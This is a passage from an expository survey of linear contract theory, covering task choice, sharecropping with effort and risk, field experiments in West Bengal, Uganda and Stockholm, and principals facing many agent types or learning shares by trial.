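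When tasks are substitutes, crossing a border means adding or dropping one task or swapping one for another, while for complements it means adding or dropping a whole group. The paper defines a wider class, All Substitutes and Complements, which allows all of these changes. Since the agent's costs rise with his share, he can only add tasks or swap one for a more expensive one. The score therefore still rises each time, and there are at most on the order of n² breakpoints. The class does not allow a swap of two cheap tasks for one expensive one, as in the example with diminishing returns. The paper conjectures that, under mild assumptions, no wider class has a similar bound.

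The principal needs the agent's best response to be easy to compute, as well as few breakpoints, but nobody has shown that it is easy to compute throughout this class. The paper shows that it is when the possible changes in the agent's choice at a border form a short, known list. The method starts with prices so high that the agent would do nothing, then lowers them one at a time to their true level. His choice changes at most once for each price. One example is an agent with several ways of designing a product and several ways of testing it, where the designs are substitutes for one another, as are the tests, but a better design makes testing more worthwhile.

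### Dividing time among activities

An agent may also decide how much time to give to each task. *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids* (Klimm, Lippke and Warode, 2026) models an agent who divides his effort among n activities, with a limit on the total effort for every group of activities. The limits might be time budgets for projects and departments, or the capacity of machines that several activities share.

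If each activity has a constant cost per hour, the agent still jumps from one plan to another as his share changes, and there are on the order of n² shares to check. If each extra hour costs him more than the last, his effort changes continuously. The principal's utility then has no jumps, and its breakpoints are the shares at which the agent's effort starts to follow a different formula.

In one example, the agent can spend at most 1 hour on activity 1 and 3 hours in total. An hour of activity 1 brings in 27 and an hour of activity 2 brings in 81. Spending x₁ and x₂ hours on the two activities costs him x₁²/2 + 3x₂².

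| Share α | Hours on activity 1 | Hours on activity 2 | Expected reward | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/27 ≈ 0.037 | 1 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 65 |
| 4/27 ≈ 0.148 | 1 | 2 | 189 | 161 |
| 11/54 ≈ 0.204 | 1 | 2 | 189 | 150.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 3 | 243 | 162 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 243 | 121.5 |

When the agent's share reaches 4/27, he has used up his time. A slightly higher share gets the principal nothing extra, so her utility falls. From 11/54, he finds it worthwhile to move time from activity 1 to activity 2, and her utility rises again until he has moved all of it. The two peaks in her utility are almost equal, and the higher one is at a share of 1/3.

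Both peaks here are at breakpoints, but with smooth effort the best share can also lie between two breakpoints, because the expected reward may rise along a piece. Klimm and colleagues show that the curve can have nearly 2ⁿ pieces, and that finding the best share is NP-hard. The difficulty comes entirely from the shape of the curve, since the agent's best division of time at any share is quick to compute, unlike in the subset-sum example.

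The principal can ignore every share α above 1/2. With these quadratic costs, raising the share by some factor raises the expected reward by at most the same factor, so her utility grows no faster than α(1 − α), which falls once α passes 1/2. She can get within a fraction ε of her maximum utility by trying on the order of 1/ε shares between 0 and 1/2.

### Tasks tried one after another

In the cases above, the agent chooses all his tasks before he sees any results. But a recruiter who interviews candidates can stop when he finds a good one. *Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) models an agent who tries tasks one at a time, sees each result before he decides whether to go on, and hands in only the best. There can be more than two outcomes, each with its own reward.

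For a given share α, the agent faces the Pandora's box search problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Each task has a reservation value z, the payment already in hand that would make the agent indifferent about trying the task. The best strategy is to try tasks from the highest reservation value to the lowest, and to stop when the best payment in hand exceeds the next task's reservation value. If a task costs c and produces a reward r with probability p and nothing otherwise, then z = αr − c/p.

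Suppose candidate A has a 50% chance of being worth 10 to the firm, candidate B has a 20% chance of being worth 20, and each interview costs the recruiter 1. The reservation values are 10α − 2 for A and 20α − 5 for B.

| Share α | What he does | Expected reward | Expected cost | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Interviews A only | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | Interviews A, then B if A is unsuitable | 7 | 1.5 | 5.25 |
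| 0.30 | Interviews B, then A if B is unsuitable | 8 | 1.8 | 5.60 |

A share of 0.30 is best for the firm. At that share, the agent changes only the order of the interviews, which is worth 1 to the firm on average because he no longer stops at A without having seen B.

The strategy can change only where the reservation values of two tasks cross, or where a task's reservation value crosses the payment for some outcome. With m possible outcomes, each reservation value is a curve made of at most m straight pieces, which gives the earlier limit on the order of n²m breakpoints. Ezra and colleagues show that the principal can find all the breakpoints quickly and compute what she earns at each.

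That result needs the tasks to be independent. If a failure at one task gives information about the others' chances of success, it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the best share, even when every task either succeeds or fails. The agent then cares about the chance that at least one task in a set succeeds, and that chance can be any function of the kind that gave 2ⁿ − 1 breakpoints above.

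In *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids*, Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing (2026) let the agent hand in several results, subject to rules about which ones can go together. Their example is a fund manager who researches investments one by one and has to keep the portfolio diversified. There are at most 20n²m² breakpoints, and a simple rule gives the agent's best strategy at each. Finding the best share can still be extremely hard, because the principal cannot always work out her average reward, even when she knows the agent's strategy exactly.

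This happens, for example, when the tasks are links in a network and the agent may not hand in links that form a loop. The principal's average reward then depends on the probability that a random set of links connects two given points, and computing that probability is a hard counting problem. If the only rule is a limit on how many results the agent may hand in, the calculation is easy and the principal can quickly find the best share to offer him.

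## A crop shared between landlord and tenant

Under a sharecropping contract, a tenant farms a landlord's land and gives her a fraction of the crop, very often half, instead of a fixed rent. The economist Alfred Marshall pointed out in 1890 that a tenant who hands over half his output will not do any work that returns less than twice what it takes to reward him. Suppose an hour of weeding adds 10 to the crop, and he needs a reward of at least 6 to do it. The weeding is worth doing, but he would get only 5 of the 10, so he leaves the weeds.

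The salesperson could only visit customers or stay at his desk, but a farmer can weed for slightly longer or spread slightly less fertilizer. A small change in the farmer's share of the crop therefore leads to a small change in what he does.

### Effort in small amounts

Suppose the tenant chooses a level of effort e between 0 and 1. The crop is worth e on average, and the effort costs him e²/2. The weather also affects the crop, so the landlord cannot work out his effort from the harvest. With a share α, his utility is

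αe − e²/2

A little more effort earns him α per unit and costs him e per unit, so he works until e = α. The landlord's expected utility is therefore

(1 − α)α

The landlord's utility rises smoothly from 0 to 1/4 as the tenant's share goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at a share of 1. With equal shares, the tenant gets 1/8, so total welfare is 3/8. If the tenant kept the whole crop, he would choose an effort of 1 and welfare would be 1/2. Sharing the crop equally therefore loses a quarter of the possible welfare.

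The tenant's graph still has one straight line per action, but he now has infinitely many actions. The upper envelope of these lines is the curve α²/2. Each line touches the envelope at a single point, so the envelope has no corners and the landlord's curve has no jumps.

The jumps return if the tenant can choose only certain levels of effort, such as 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. With this cost function, the breakpoint between two neighboring levels is halfway between them.

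| Breakpoint | Effort just below it | Effort at it | Landlord gets just below it | Landlord gets at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.219 |
| 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.156 | 0.3125 |
| 5/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| 7/8 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.125 |

The landlord does best by giving the tenant with five effort levels 3/8 of the crop, which earns her 0.3125. She can get at most 0.25 from a tenant who varies his effort freely. At a share of 3/8, the flexible tenant would supply an effort of 3/8. The tenant with five levels is indifferent between 1/4 and 1/2, and by the usual convention he picks 1/2, so she gets the extra effort without giving him a larger share.

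The smooth curve passes through the midpoint of every jump in the landlord's utility, and the jumps shrink as the number of effort levels grows. If neighboring levels are a distance d apart, the jump at a breakpoint β is (1 − β)d. With eleven levels, the landlord does best by giving the tenant a share of 0.45, which earns her 0.275, and the jump there is 0.055. With 101 levels, the best share is 0.495, which earns her 0.2525, and the jump is about 0.005.

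A small mistake in the share therefore does the landlord much less harm. In the three-action example, offering one percentage point too little at the upper breakpoint reduced the principal's utility by about a third. Here a share of 0.49 or 0.51 instead of 0.50 lowers the landlord's utility only from 0.25 to 0.2499. She also doesn't need to know how hard the tenant finds the work to choose the best share. If his cost is ke²/2, where k measures how quickly effort becomes costly, he chooses e = α/k and she gets (1 − α)α/k. A larger k lowers her utility at every share between 0 and 1, but the best share is still 1/2. The same is true of any effort that can be varied in small steps and has a cost of this form, such as the amount of text a language model generates before it answers.

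The top is at 1/2 because a quadratic cost makes output proportional to the tenant's share. More generally, suppose output is proportional to α^η, where η is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which output rises when the share rises by 1%. The landlord then maximizes (1 − α)α^η, and her best share is

α = η/(1 + η)

This gives 1/2 when η is 1, but only 1/3 when η is 1/2.

### A tenant who dislikes risk

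A bad harvest can leave a poor farmer hungry, so he is unlikely to care only about his average income. The standard way to include risk is to let output be e plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². The landlord pays the tenant a share α of output plus a fixed sum F, which is negative if he pays her rent. The tenant has exponential utility, so his dislike of a given gamble does not depend on his wealth. He values a normally distributed income at its mean minus r/2 times its variance, where r measures his risk aversion.

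His income has a variance of α²σ², so after the cost of his effort the contract is worth this much to him:

F + αe − ke²/2 − rα²σ²/2

1. The fixed sum and the risk do not depend on his effort, so he chooses e = α/k as before.
2. The landlord sets F so that he is only just willing to accept. Whatever the two of them gain in total then goes to her, so she wants the share that maximizes the total, α/k − α²/(2k) − rα²σ²/2.
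3. Raising α slightly changes this total at a rate of 1/k − α/k − rασ². Setting the rate to zero gives

α = 1/(1 + r·k·σ²)

The share falls if the tenant is more risk-averse, if the harvest is more uncertain, or if effort becomes costly more quickly. The last of these matters because a larger k makes effort respond less to the share, so she gets less in return for the risk she puts on him. With k = 1 and a tenant who would otherwise earn nothing, the formula gives:

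| r·σ² | Tenant's share | Average output | Fixed sum paid to the tenant | Landlord gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.125 |

The landlord can profitably raise the tenant's share if she can reduce the noise. Much of the risk in farming comes from weather, which also affects the neighbors. If three-quarters of the variance comes from the weather and she rewards the tenant for beating the village average, σ² falls to a quarter of its old value. If rσ² was initially 1, the optimal share rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Holmström gives this as the reason for judging people against others who face the same conditions, though he warns that doing so can discourage cooperation between coworkers.

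### Why the landlord would pay in proportion at all

The derivation assumed a linear contract, but in a one-off relationship with normally distributed noise the landlord can do better. Mirrlees found that the landlord can come close to the ideal result by punishing very rare failures very severely. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and hard work adds 1 to average output, an output at least 3 below the hard worker's average is about 17 times as likely when the tenant is idle. An output at least 5 below is about 110 times as likely, and a hard worker produces one only once in 3.5 million seasons. The landlord can therefore pay a flat wage with a ruinous penalty for a catastrophic harvest, which deters idleness while exposing a hard-working tenant to almost no risk.

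This scheme works only if the tenant chooses his effort once, before he sees anything. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2018) notes that agents can game it once the model includes time. A farmer who can see in June that his crop is far from a catastrophe can stop working until it gets close to one.

Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 proof that linear pay is best relies on an agent who can adjust his effort in this way. Because the tenant has exponential utility, his past earnings don't affect how he weighs the next day's risks. If the days are alike, the landlord faces the same problem every morning, and her best solution is to reward a good day by the same amount whenever it comes. The tenant's pay for the season is then a fixed sum plus a constant amount for each good day, which is linear in the total. If the days are short and each contributes little, the total is approximately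 normal. The landlord can therefore compute her best contract as if she faced the problem only once and could use only linear rules, as Holmström and Milgrom noted in an early version of the paper. This gives the formula above.

Holmström and Milgrom attribute the result partly to the tenant's many strategies, which would let him exploit a more complicated schedule. But farming doesn't fully fit their assumptions. A day's work at planting time has a different effect from a day's work mid-season, and a poor family probably fears losing a harvest more than a rich one does.

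### Three routes to a half share

If the tenant does not mind risk, the formula gives him the whole crop, but the smooth hump-shaped curve for such a tenant peaked at a half share. The results differ because the formula assumes the landlord can charge rent, so she can let him keep the whole crop and collect a fixed sum of 1/2. If the tenant has no money to pay rent, limited liability rules this out. Her only income is then her part of the crop, which is worth most to her at a half share.

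In *Empowerment and Efficiency* (2002), Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak work out the cases in between. In their model the crop either succeeds or fails, and the tenant is risk-neutral and cannot lose more than his wealth. With the cost function used here and no better job elsewhere, a tenant with wealth below 1/8 gets a half share and pays all his wealth as rent. Between 1/8 and 1/2, his share is the square root of twice his wealth, so a tenant with 0.28 keeps about three-quarters of the crop. A tenant with 1/2 or more keeps the whole crop and pays a fixed rent.

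Risk can also produce an exact half share. When rkσ² = 1, the landlord offers the tenant half of the crop and no fixed sum, the same contract she would offer a penniless, risk-neutral tenant. Output and the landlord's income are the same in both cases, but the risk-averse tenant's net payoff is 0 instead of 1/8, because bearing the risk is equivalent to losing 1/8.

The third route involves work by the landlord and does not depend on risk or poverty. Economists have long noted that some landlords contribute to the farm themselves, for instance by managing it, and *Revisiting the Eswaran-Kotwal Model of Tenancy* (Ghatak and Mookherjee, 2024) returns to models in which both sides contribute. Suppose output is the sum of the two efforts, each side's effort costs half its square, and neither side can observe the other's. If the tenant's share is α, the tenant supplies effort α and the landlord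 1 − α. Output is therefore 1 whatever the share, but the total cost of effort varies and is lowest when they split the work and the crop equally.

Half shares are therefore weak evidence for any one explanation of them, but the explanations have different implications when conditions change. If tenants are short of money, their shares should rise as they become richer. If they fear risk, their shares should rise where the weather is steadier. If the landlord's own work matters, a law that raises the tenant's share may discourage her from contributing.

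West Bengal provided a large natural test. In 1977 a new state government began to enforce a law under which registered sharecroppers owed the landlord no more than a quarter of the crop and were largely safe from eviction. By 1993 more than 65% of an estimated 2.3 million sharecroppers had registered. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the tenant can fall back on the legal contract, so the landlord has to offer him at least as much, which she does by raising his share. The researchers compared West Bengal with neighboring Bangladesh, and districts where many tenants registered with districts where few did, and concluded that the reform raised productivity.

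However, the reform both raised the tenant's share and protected him from eviction. A tenant who expects to stay has more reason to invest in the land, but he may also work less hard without the threat of eviction. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the larger share.

### An experiment in Uganda

Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Hazard*, changed only the tenant's share of the crop. They worked with the Ugandan branch of BRAC, a development charity that rented plots of about half an acre to young women who wanted to farm and gave every tenant seeds and training. In 2014, 304 tenants in 237 villages signed contracts that let them keep half of the crop.

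Some tenants learned only after signing that their terms had improved. The researchers had assigned the changes to villages at random. In some villages nothing changed, in others tenants could keep 75% of the crop, and in a third group they still kept 50% but would also receive cash at harvest. Since all the tenants had agreed to the same contract, a difference between the groups could not be due to better farmers picking better terms.

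The researchers included the cash because a higher share rewards effort but also makes the tenant richer and exposes her to more risk, either of which could change how she farms. Half of the cash group got a sure payment of a quarter of the median harvest from an earlier season. The other half got either a fifth or three-tenths of that harvest, with equal chances. If the cash had raised output as much as the higher share did, income would have been the likely explanation for the higher share's effect.

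A tenant who owes part of her crop has a reason to hide some of it, and more reason at 50% than at 75%. The researchers therefore didn't rely on what the tenants reported. Shortly before the harvest, agriculture students counted and assessed the plants in sample squares on each plot, and the researchers valued the expected crop at local market prices. These are the results in US dollars, adjusted for local prices:

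| Terms | Average crop per plot | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant keeps 50% | 95 | | |
| Tenant keeps 75% | 151 | +56 | 19 |
| 50% plus sure cash | 113 | +18 | 26 |
| 50% plus risky cash | 88 | −7 | 16 |

Increasing the tenant's share of the crop from 50% to 75% raised output by 59%. In the model with quadratic cost, effort equals the share, so output should rise by 50%. The estimate is consistent with that prediction, but its margin of error runs from about 20% to almost 100%, so much smaller or larger effects are also possible.

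The landlord's part of the crop fell from about $48 to $38, a drop of 20%, compared with 25% in the model. For example, if a plot yields 100 when the tenant keeps half, the landlord gets 50. If it yields 160 when the tenant keeps 75%, she gets 40. Output would have to double for her to break even. The tenants' part rose from $48 to about $114. Burchardi and colleagues estimate that, with ordinary levels of risk aversion, tenants on the 50% contract would have needed an extra $45 to $55 a season to be as well off as those on the 75% contract. The tenants gained several times what the landlord lost, but a landlord who cared only about her own income would not have made the change.

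The elasticity formula can estimate which tenant's share is best for the landlord. Output rose 59% when the share rose 50%, an elasticity of about 1.15, which puts the best share at 53%. She would earn less than 1% more there than at 50%. Given the margin of error, the best share could be anywhere from about a third to 63%, so the experiment gives her no clear reason to abandon the customary half, and it suggests that 75% is too generous from her side.

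The evidence that incentives, not income, caused the increase is good but not conclusive. The two cash groups taken together produced only $5 more than the group with unchanged terms, and the gap between them and the high-share group is unlikely to be due to chance. But the sure cash on its own raised output by $18, and the data are consistent with a true effect as large as that of the higher share.

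### What the tenants did with a larger share

The tenants on 75% did not report longer hours on their plots. They spent more than twice as much on fertilizer, though from a base of about a dollar, owned 30% more tools, and got eight more days of unpaid help per season from family and friends. Burchardi and colleagues calculate that these inputs account for about half of the extra output. "Effort" in the model is therefore best read as everything the tenant puts into the plot.

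They attribute most of the rest to riskier farming. Tenants with the higher share were more likely to grow maize and tomatoes, and they harvested far more peanuts, which made up over half of the increase in value. All three crops are more sensitive to rainfall than beans. These tenants' harvests were also more than twice as sensitive to the weather as other tenants' harvests, and the gain at the 90th percentile of output was four times the gain at the median. The researchers note that the spread could also have arisen because the ablest farmers responded most.

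This fits poorly with the formula 1/(1 + r·k·σ²), which treats the noise as given, and even worse with exponential utility. A tenant with exponential utility who can choose how much risk to take keeps the risk to her own income constant, so she should make the crop a third less risky when her share rises from 50% to 75%. The Ugandan tenants made it riskier. The reason may be that people accept more risk as they become richer. Tenants with sure cash did seem to take slightly more risk, and those with risky cash slightly less.

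A strong incentive can also draw effort away from things that nobody measures, a problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed with the same linear model. One of their examples is a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. A tenant with a one-season contract might likewise exhaust the soil. The researchers tested the soil at the end of the second season and found no sign of this, though two seasons are a short time for soil to deteriorate. The tenants' households also did not lose income from other work.

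Several features of the experiment limit what it says about other places:

- The effect was 69% in the first season and 27% in the second. Rain explains much of the difference in the researchers' calculations, but in the second season BRAC also told the tenants about their new terms three months late.
- About a quarter of the original tenants were missing from the first crop survey. The output result survives various assumptions about them, but the findings on fertilizer and tools are more fragile.
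- The tenants were young women with more schooling than most Ugandan tenant farmers, and those with more schooling responded more. For a farmer with average schooling, the effect might be about 40% smaller, which would mean roughly 35% more output.
- BRAC's seeds and training were the same for everyone. A landlord who contributes her own work might do less of it when her share falls from 50% to 25%, and the experiment could not capture that.

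### Street papers in Stockholm, and two less encouraging tests

In a more recent experiment, *Labor Supply under Temporary Wage Increases*, Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026) tested a smaller change among people who sell *Situation Sthlm*, a Stockholm street paper. Many of the sellers have no permanent home. They buy each copy for 40 kronor, sell it for 80, and can return what they don't sell, so they keep half of the revenue. In autumn 2024 a staff member flipped a coin in front of each of 109 sellers. The winners got 10 kronor more for every copy of the October issue that they sold through a payment app, which raised their share from 50% to 62.5% on most sales. The others had to wait until the next issue for the bonus.

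With the bonus, sales rose by 21%, from about 111 copies to 134, and time at work rose from about 27 hours a month to 38. In the model where effort equals the share, sales would rise by 25%. Some economists had reason to expect the bonus to reduce sales, because studies of New York cabdrivers had suggested that drivers stop work once they reach a certain income, so that better pay shortens the working day. A seller with a fixed monthly income target would need to sell 20% fewer copies with the bonus.

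Ekman and colleagues also looked at the same sellers' records from the year before, when there was no experiment. Recorded hours were shorter on days when hourly earnings were high, which looked like strong income targeting. But hourly earnings are sales divided by hours, so any error in the recorded hours pushes hours and hourly earnings in opposite directions. The contrast with the experiment is a good reason to trust experiments over records here. Surveys may not be reliable either, as only 10% of the sellers who answered one afterwards said they had worked more because of the bonus.

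The result is weaker than the headline figure suggests. By chance, the coin toss tended to pick people who had sold less in the previous year, so the estimate depends on how the analysis corrects for this. Without a correction, the effect is smaller and uncertain. A method that follows each seller over time gives about 13 extra copies instead of 23. Almost all of the increase came from people who already sold a lot, and below-average sellers did not respond. The bonus also lasted only a month, and people may work extra hours for a month without keeping them up all year.

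Other experiments have found that sharing matters less, or does more harm, than the model implies. *Unfair Incentives* compared real tenants in Ethiopia who did a farming-like task under different contracts. They produced 11% less under a sharecropping contract than under a fixed rent, which fits Marshall's argument. But they produced no more for a share than for a fixed wage, even though a fixed wage gives the tenant in the model no reason to work. The poor result came from people who were sharecroppers in real life, and in one region they produced less for a share than for a wage. As the title implies, they may have seen the split as unfair, which the model leaves out because its tenant compares only his own payment and cost.

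*Paying Gig Workers* (2019) went in the opposite direction from the Ugandan experiment. It halved the commission of freelancers on an online platform and added a fixed payment for each order they processed. Sales did not fall noticeably, and the freelancers worked as much as before. They still earned more by taking more orders, and the change mainly weakened the reward for selling more on each one, so these results don't necessarily mean that the share hardly mattered.

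## One share offered to many agents, and finding it by trial

A firm with two hundred salespeople usually offers them all the same commission, although some find customers far more easily than others. Contract theorists call an agent's private costs and abilities his type. The principal may know how common each type is but not which type a given agent is, so she has to choose one share for all of them.

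Suppose half the agents have the costs from the three-action example, 1 for moderate effort and 2 for high effort. The other half have costs 60% higher, so their breakpoints are 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Share α | Able agent does | She gets from him | Less able agent does | She gets from him | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Moderate effort | 3 | Nothing | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.40 | Moderate effort | 2.40 | Moderate effort | 2.40 | 2.40 |
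| 0.50 | High effort | 3 | Moderate effort | 2 | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | High effort | 1.20 | High effort | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The principal's curve is the average of the two agents' curves, and the best single share is 1/2. If she could tell the agents apart, she would give the less able ones 0.4 and earn 2.70 on average. With a single share, she pays the less able agents a tenth of the reward more than she needs to for the same work.

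The principal's average utility still falls as the share rises, except for upward jumps where a type switches actions. Each jump is scaled by the probability of that type. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) note in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* that with n actions and K types the curve has at most nK pieces. The best share is still either 0 or one at which some type switches actions, so the principal can find it by checking each of these shares.

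Finding the best contract of any form becomes much harder. Instead of one linear program per action, she would need one for every way of assigning actions to types, which for five actions and twenty types is about 95 trillion. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that even getting within a certain fixed percentage of the best contract is NP-hard, and five actions are enough to make it so. The same is true if she offers a menu of contracts and lets each agent pick one. (A menu of plain shares would be pointless, since everyone would pick the largest.)

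### When the jumps disappear

Now take a single task worth 1, and let the agents' costs range evenly from 0 to 1. At a share of α, the agents with costs up to α accept, so a fraction α of them do the task and the principal gets

α(1 − α)

on average. This is the same smooth hump that the landlord faced with a risk-neutral tenant who could vary his effort freely. The match holds for the jagged version too: four equally common types with costs of 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 reproduce the curve of the tenant with five effort levels. From average output alone, the principal cannot tell whether a higher share makes everyone work a little harder or makes a few more people say yes.

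A jump appears wherever a noticeable proportion of the agents change their action at exactly the same share. If no such group exists, the curve is continuous. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, use a model that makes this easy to see. Each action requires a fixed amount of effort, and agents differ only in a cost factor c, the cost to them of a unit of effort. In the three-action example, an agent makes at least a moderate effort if c is at most 4α, and a high effort if c is at most 2α. Writing G(x) for the proportion of agents whose factor is at most x, the principal gets

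(1 − α) × [4G(4α) + 2G(2α)]

and this has no jumps if G has none. Here are her results when all agents are identical and when their cost factors range evenly over 10% or 50% either side of 1:

| Share α | Identical agents | Costs within 10% | Costs within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.275 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 1.81 |
| 0.375 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
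| 0.55 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.34 |

The principal's utility is continuous in the share she offers, but it can still change steeply. When costs vary by 10%, her utility climbs from 0 to 2.90 between shares of 0.225 and 0.275, so offering slightly too little still reduces it sharply. When costs vary by 50%, the best share is 0.375. Offering one percentage point less lowers her utility by 0.08, and offering one point more lowers it by 0.02.

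The formula also shows that the principal never loses when the agents become more able in this sense, because a larger G raises her utility at every share. By contrast, Alon and colleagues show that a principal who always offers the best menu of contracts can earn less from a population with lower costs, and that the menu may need about as many contracts as there are types.

### How much one share can lose

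With one type, the best share earns the principal at least 1/n of the highest welfare. With K equally common types, she can guarantee at least 1/(nK) of the average welfare by picking whichever type's best share earns her the most overall. Guruganesh and colleagues reduce this loss factor from nK to at most order n log K when agents all face the same costs but differ in how productive they are.

The proof uses the fact that the same cost increases recur. Suppose the breakpoints of all types are sorted from the lowest share to the highest, and let A be the principal's utility from the best share. At each breakpoint, one type moves to an action that costs δ more and adds v to welfare, where δ and v are averaged over all agents.

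1. The breakpoint is δ/(v + δ), so the principal keeps a fraction v/(v + δ) of the average reward.
2. That reward equals the welfare V reached so far plus the cost D reached so far. Her utility is therefore (V + D) × v/(v + δ), which is never less than the smaller of V and Dv/δ.
3. Her utility is at most A. So once welfare has passed A, each further gain v is at most Aδ/D.
4. If this cost increase has now come up k times, D is at least kδ, and the gain is at most A/k.
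5. Each of the n − 1 cost increases comes up K times, once for each type. Adding everything up,

highest welfare ≤ A × [1 + (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)]

The sum in the round brackets grows like the logarithm of K. With three actions, the bound works out as follows:

| Types K | Highest welfare is at most | The simple argument gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × A | 3 × A |
| 10 | 6.9 × A | 30 × A |
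| 100 | 11.4 × A | 300 × A |
| 1,000 | 16.0 × A | 3,000 × A |

If each action also costs the same amount more than the one before, as when every extra hour is equally tiring, all (n − 1)K cost increases are equal. With three actions and 100 types, the factor then drops from 11.4 to 6.9.

No better order is possible in general. Suppose a job costs everyone 1,000, and four equally common types bring in 1,001, 1,000.50, 1,000.33 and 1,000.25 on average. The shares needed to hire one, two, three or all four types run from 99.90% to 99.975%, and each earns the principal about 0.25. The average welfare is 0.52, so the best share gets just under half of it. With K types built on the same pattern, the fraction is about 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), which keeps falling as K grows. This is the equal-revenue setting again, with types in place of actions. Guruganesh and colleagues show that if the reward is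 always either zero or one large sum, no menu can earn more than the best share. They also show how to alter the outcomes so that a single nonlinear contract earns the principal the whole welfare while the best share earns no more than before.

When types also differ in their costs, the cost increases no longer repeat and the guarantee returns to order nK. Alon and colleagues cite a result by Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti that linear contracts can lose a factor proportional to the number of types, even when each agent has only two actions.

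### When agents differ enough

Alon and colleagues show that these worst cases depend on a population that is, in effect, a single type. Their argument starts from the utility of an agent with cost factor c who gets a share α of the reward. An action with expected reward R that requires γ units of effort gives this agent αR − cγ. Dividing by α gives R − (c/α)γ, so the agent behaves like one with cost factor c/α who keeps the whole reward. At a half share, for example, this equivalent agent finds the work twice as hard.

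Take the ablest fraction q of the agents, and let c_q be the highest cost factor among them. At a share α, each of them brings in at least as much as an agent with factor c_q/α would if he kept everything. Agents with factors above c_q/α cannot generate more welfare per head than that. So if those less able agents account for a fraction η of all welfare, the principal earns at least

(1 − α) × η × q

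of the total. For example, suppose half the welfare comes from agents whose costs are more than twice the median. A half share then earns at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or an eighth of the welfare, however many actions the agents have.

The guarantee improves for some distributions of cost factors. If the factors start at zero and higher ones are never more common than lower ones, a half share earns the principal at least a quarter of the welfare. If the factors are also spread evenly up to some maximum, and the least able agents would stay idle at a half share, then no other contract or menu of contracts does better. This applies to the task worth 1, where the principal earns 1/4, half of the average welfare of 1/2.

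But a wide range of abilities does not by itself prevent large losses. Suppose cost factors are spread evenly from 1 to 100, and the job brings in 100 but costs the ablest agent 97. Only agents with factors below about 1.03 are worth hiring, and they are nearly identical, so losses can be as large as in the one-type case. Alon and colleagues therefore measure how widely the welfare is spread among the agents rather than how much the agents differ.

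They also calculate what happens when some noise disturbs a population of identical agents. With probability 1 − ε an agent has a cost factor of exactly 1, and otherwise chance picks his factor evenly from 0 to 2. The best share then earns at least ε/(4(2 − ε)) of the welfare:

| Proportion ε of agents with random costs | Guaranteed fraction of welfare |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/76 |
| 0.5 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 1/4 |

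With 10% noise, this improves on the old guarantee of 1/n only if the agent has more than 76 actions. Alon and colleagues advise against taking such constants too literally. They care more that the guarantee no longer depends on n.

In the equal-revenue case with three certain rewards of 1, 10 and 100, identical agents earn the principal 1 out of a welfare of 2.8. If a tenth of the agents have random costs, her best share is about 0.40 and she earns 1.81 out of an average welfare of 5.14, or 35%, which is far above the bound of 1/76. About 2% of the agents, for whom the most productive action now has a low cost, bring in two-thirds of her reward, while nearly everyone else takes the zero-cost action. The result therefore relies on noise that makes the work almost effortless for some agents. Noise that only changed costs by a few percent would help much less.

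### Trying shares on a grid

All of this assumes that the principal knows how common each type is and what each can do. Suppose instead that she knows nothing about costs, probabilities or types, but can try different shares over T rounds. In each round she offers a share to an agent, he chooses his best response, and she sees only the reward. (Agents who learn from earlier payments behave differently.) She wants a small regret, which is the total she loses over the T rounds compared with offering the best share every time. With rewards scaled so that the highest is 1, her regret is at most 1 per round.

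Each round spent testing a poor share costs the principal money, but if she settles too early she may never find a good one. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing which slot machines to keep playing. Good standard methods exist when the list of options is short. One is the upper confidence bound rule, in which she takes each option's average result so far, adds a margin that shrinks as the option gets more tries, and picks the option with the highest total. A neglected option has a large margin, so it gets tried, while she chooses a poor one less often once she has tried it enough.

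The principal can choose from a continuous range of shares, and her utility can jump between any two of them, but only upward as the share increases. The earlier bound also holds for any mixture of types, so a share that is too high by δ lowers her utility by at most δ. If her utility could also jump downward, no method would work. Bacchiocchi and colleagues, in their paper on piecewise linear rewards, give the example of a utility that is zero everywhere except on one tiny interval, which she has almost no chance of hitting.

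Zhu and colleagues therefore let her try only the shares 0, δ, 2δ and so on up to 1, and apply the upper confidence bound rule to them. Some share on this grid is at most δ above the best one, so restricting herself to the grid costs her no more than δ per round, or δT in total. Choosing among about 1/δ shares costs her on the order of √(T log T/δ). A finer grid reduces the first cost and raises the second, and the two balance when δ is the cube root of (log T)/T. Her regret is then at most

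2 × T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3)

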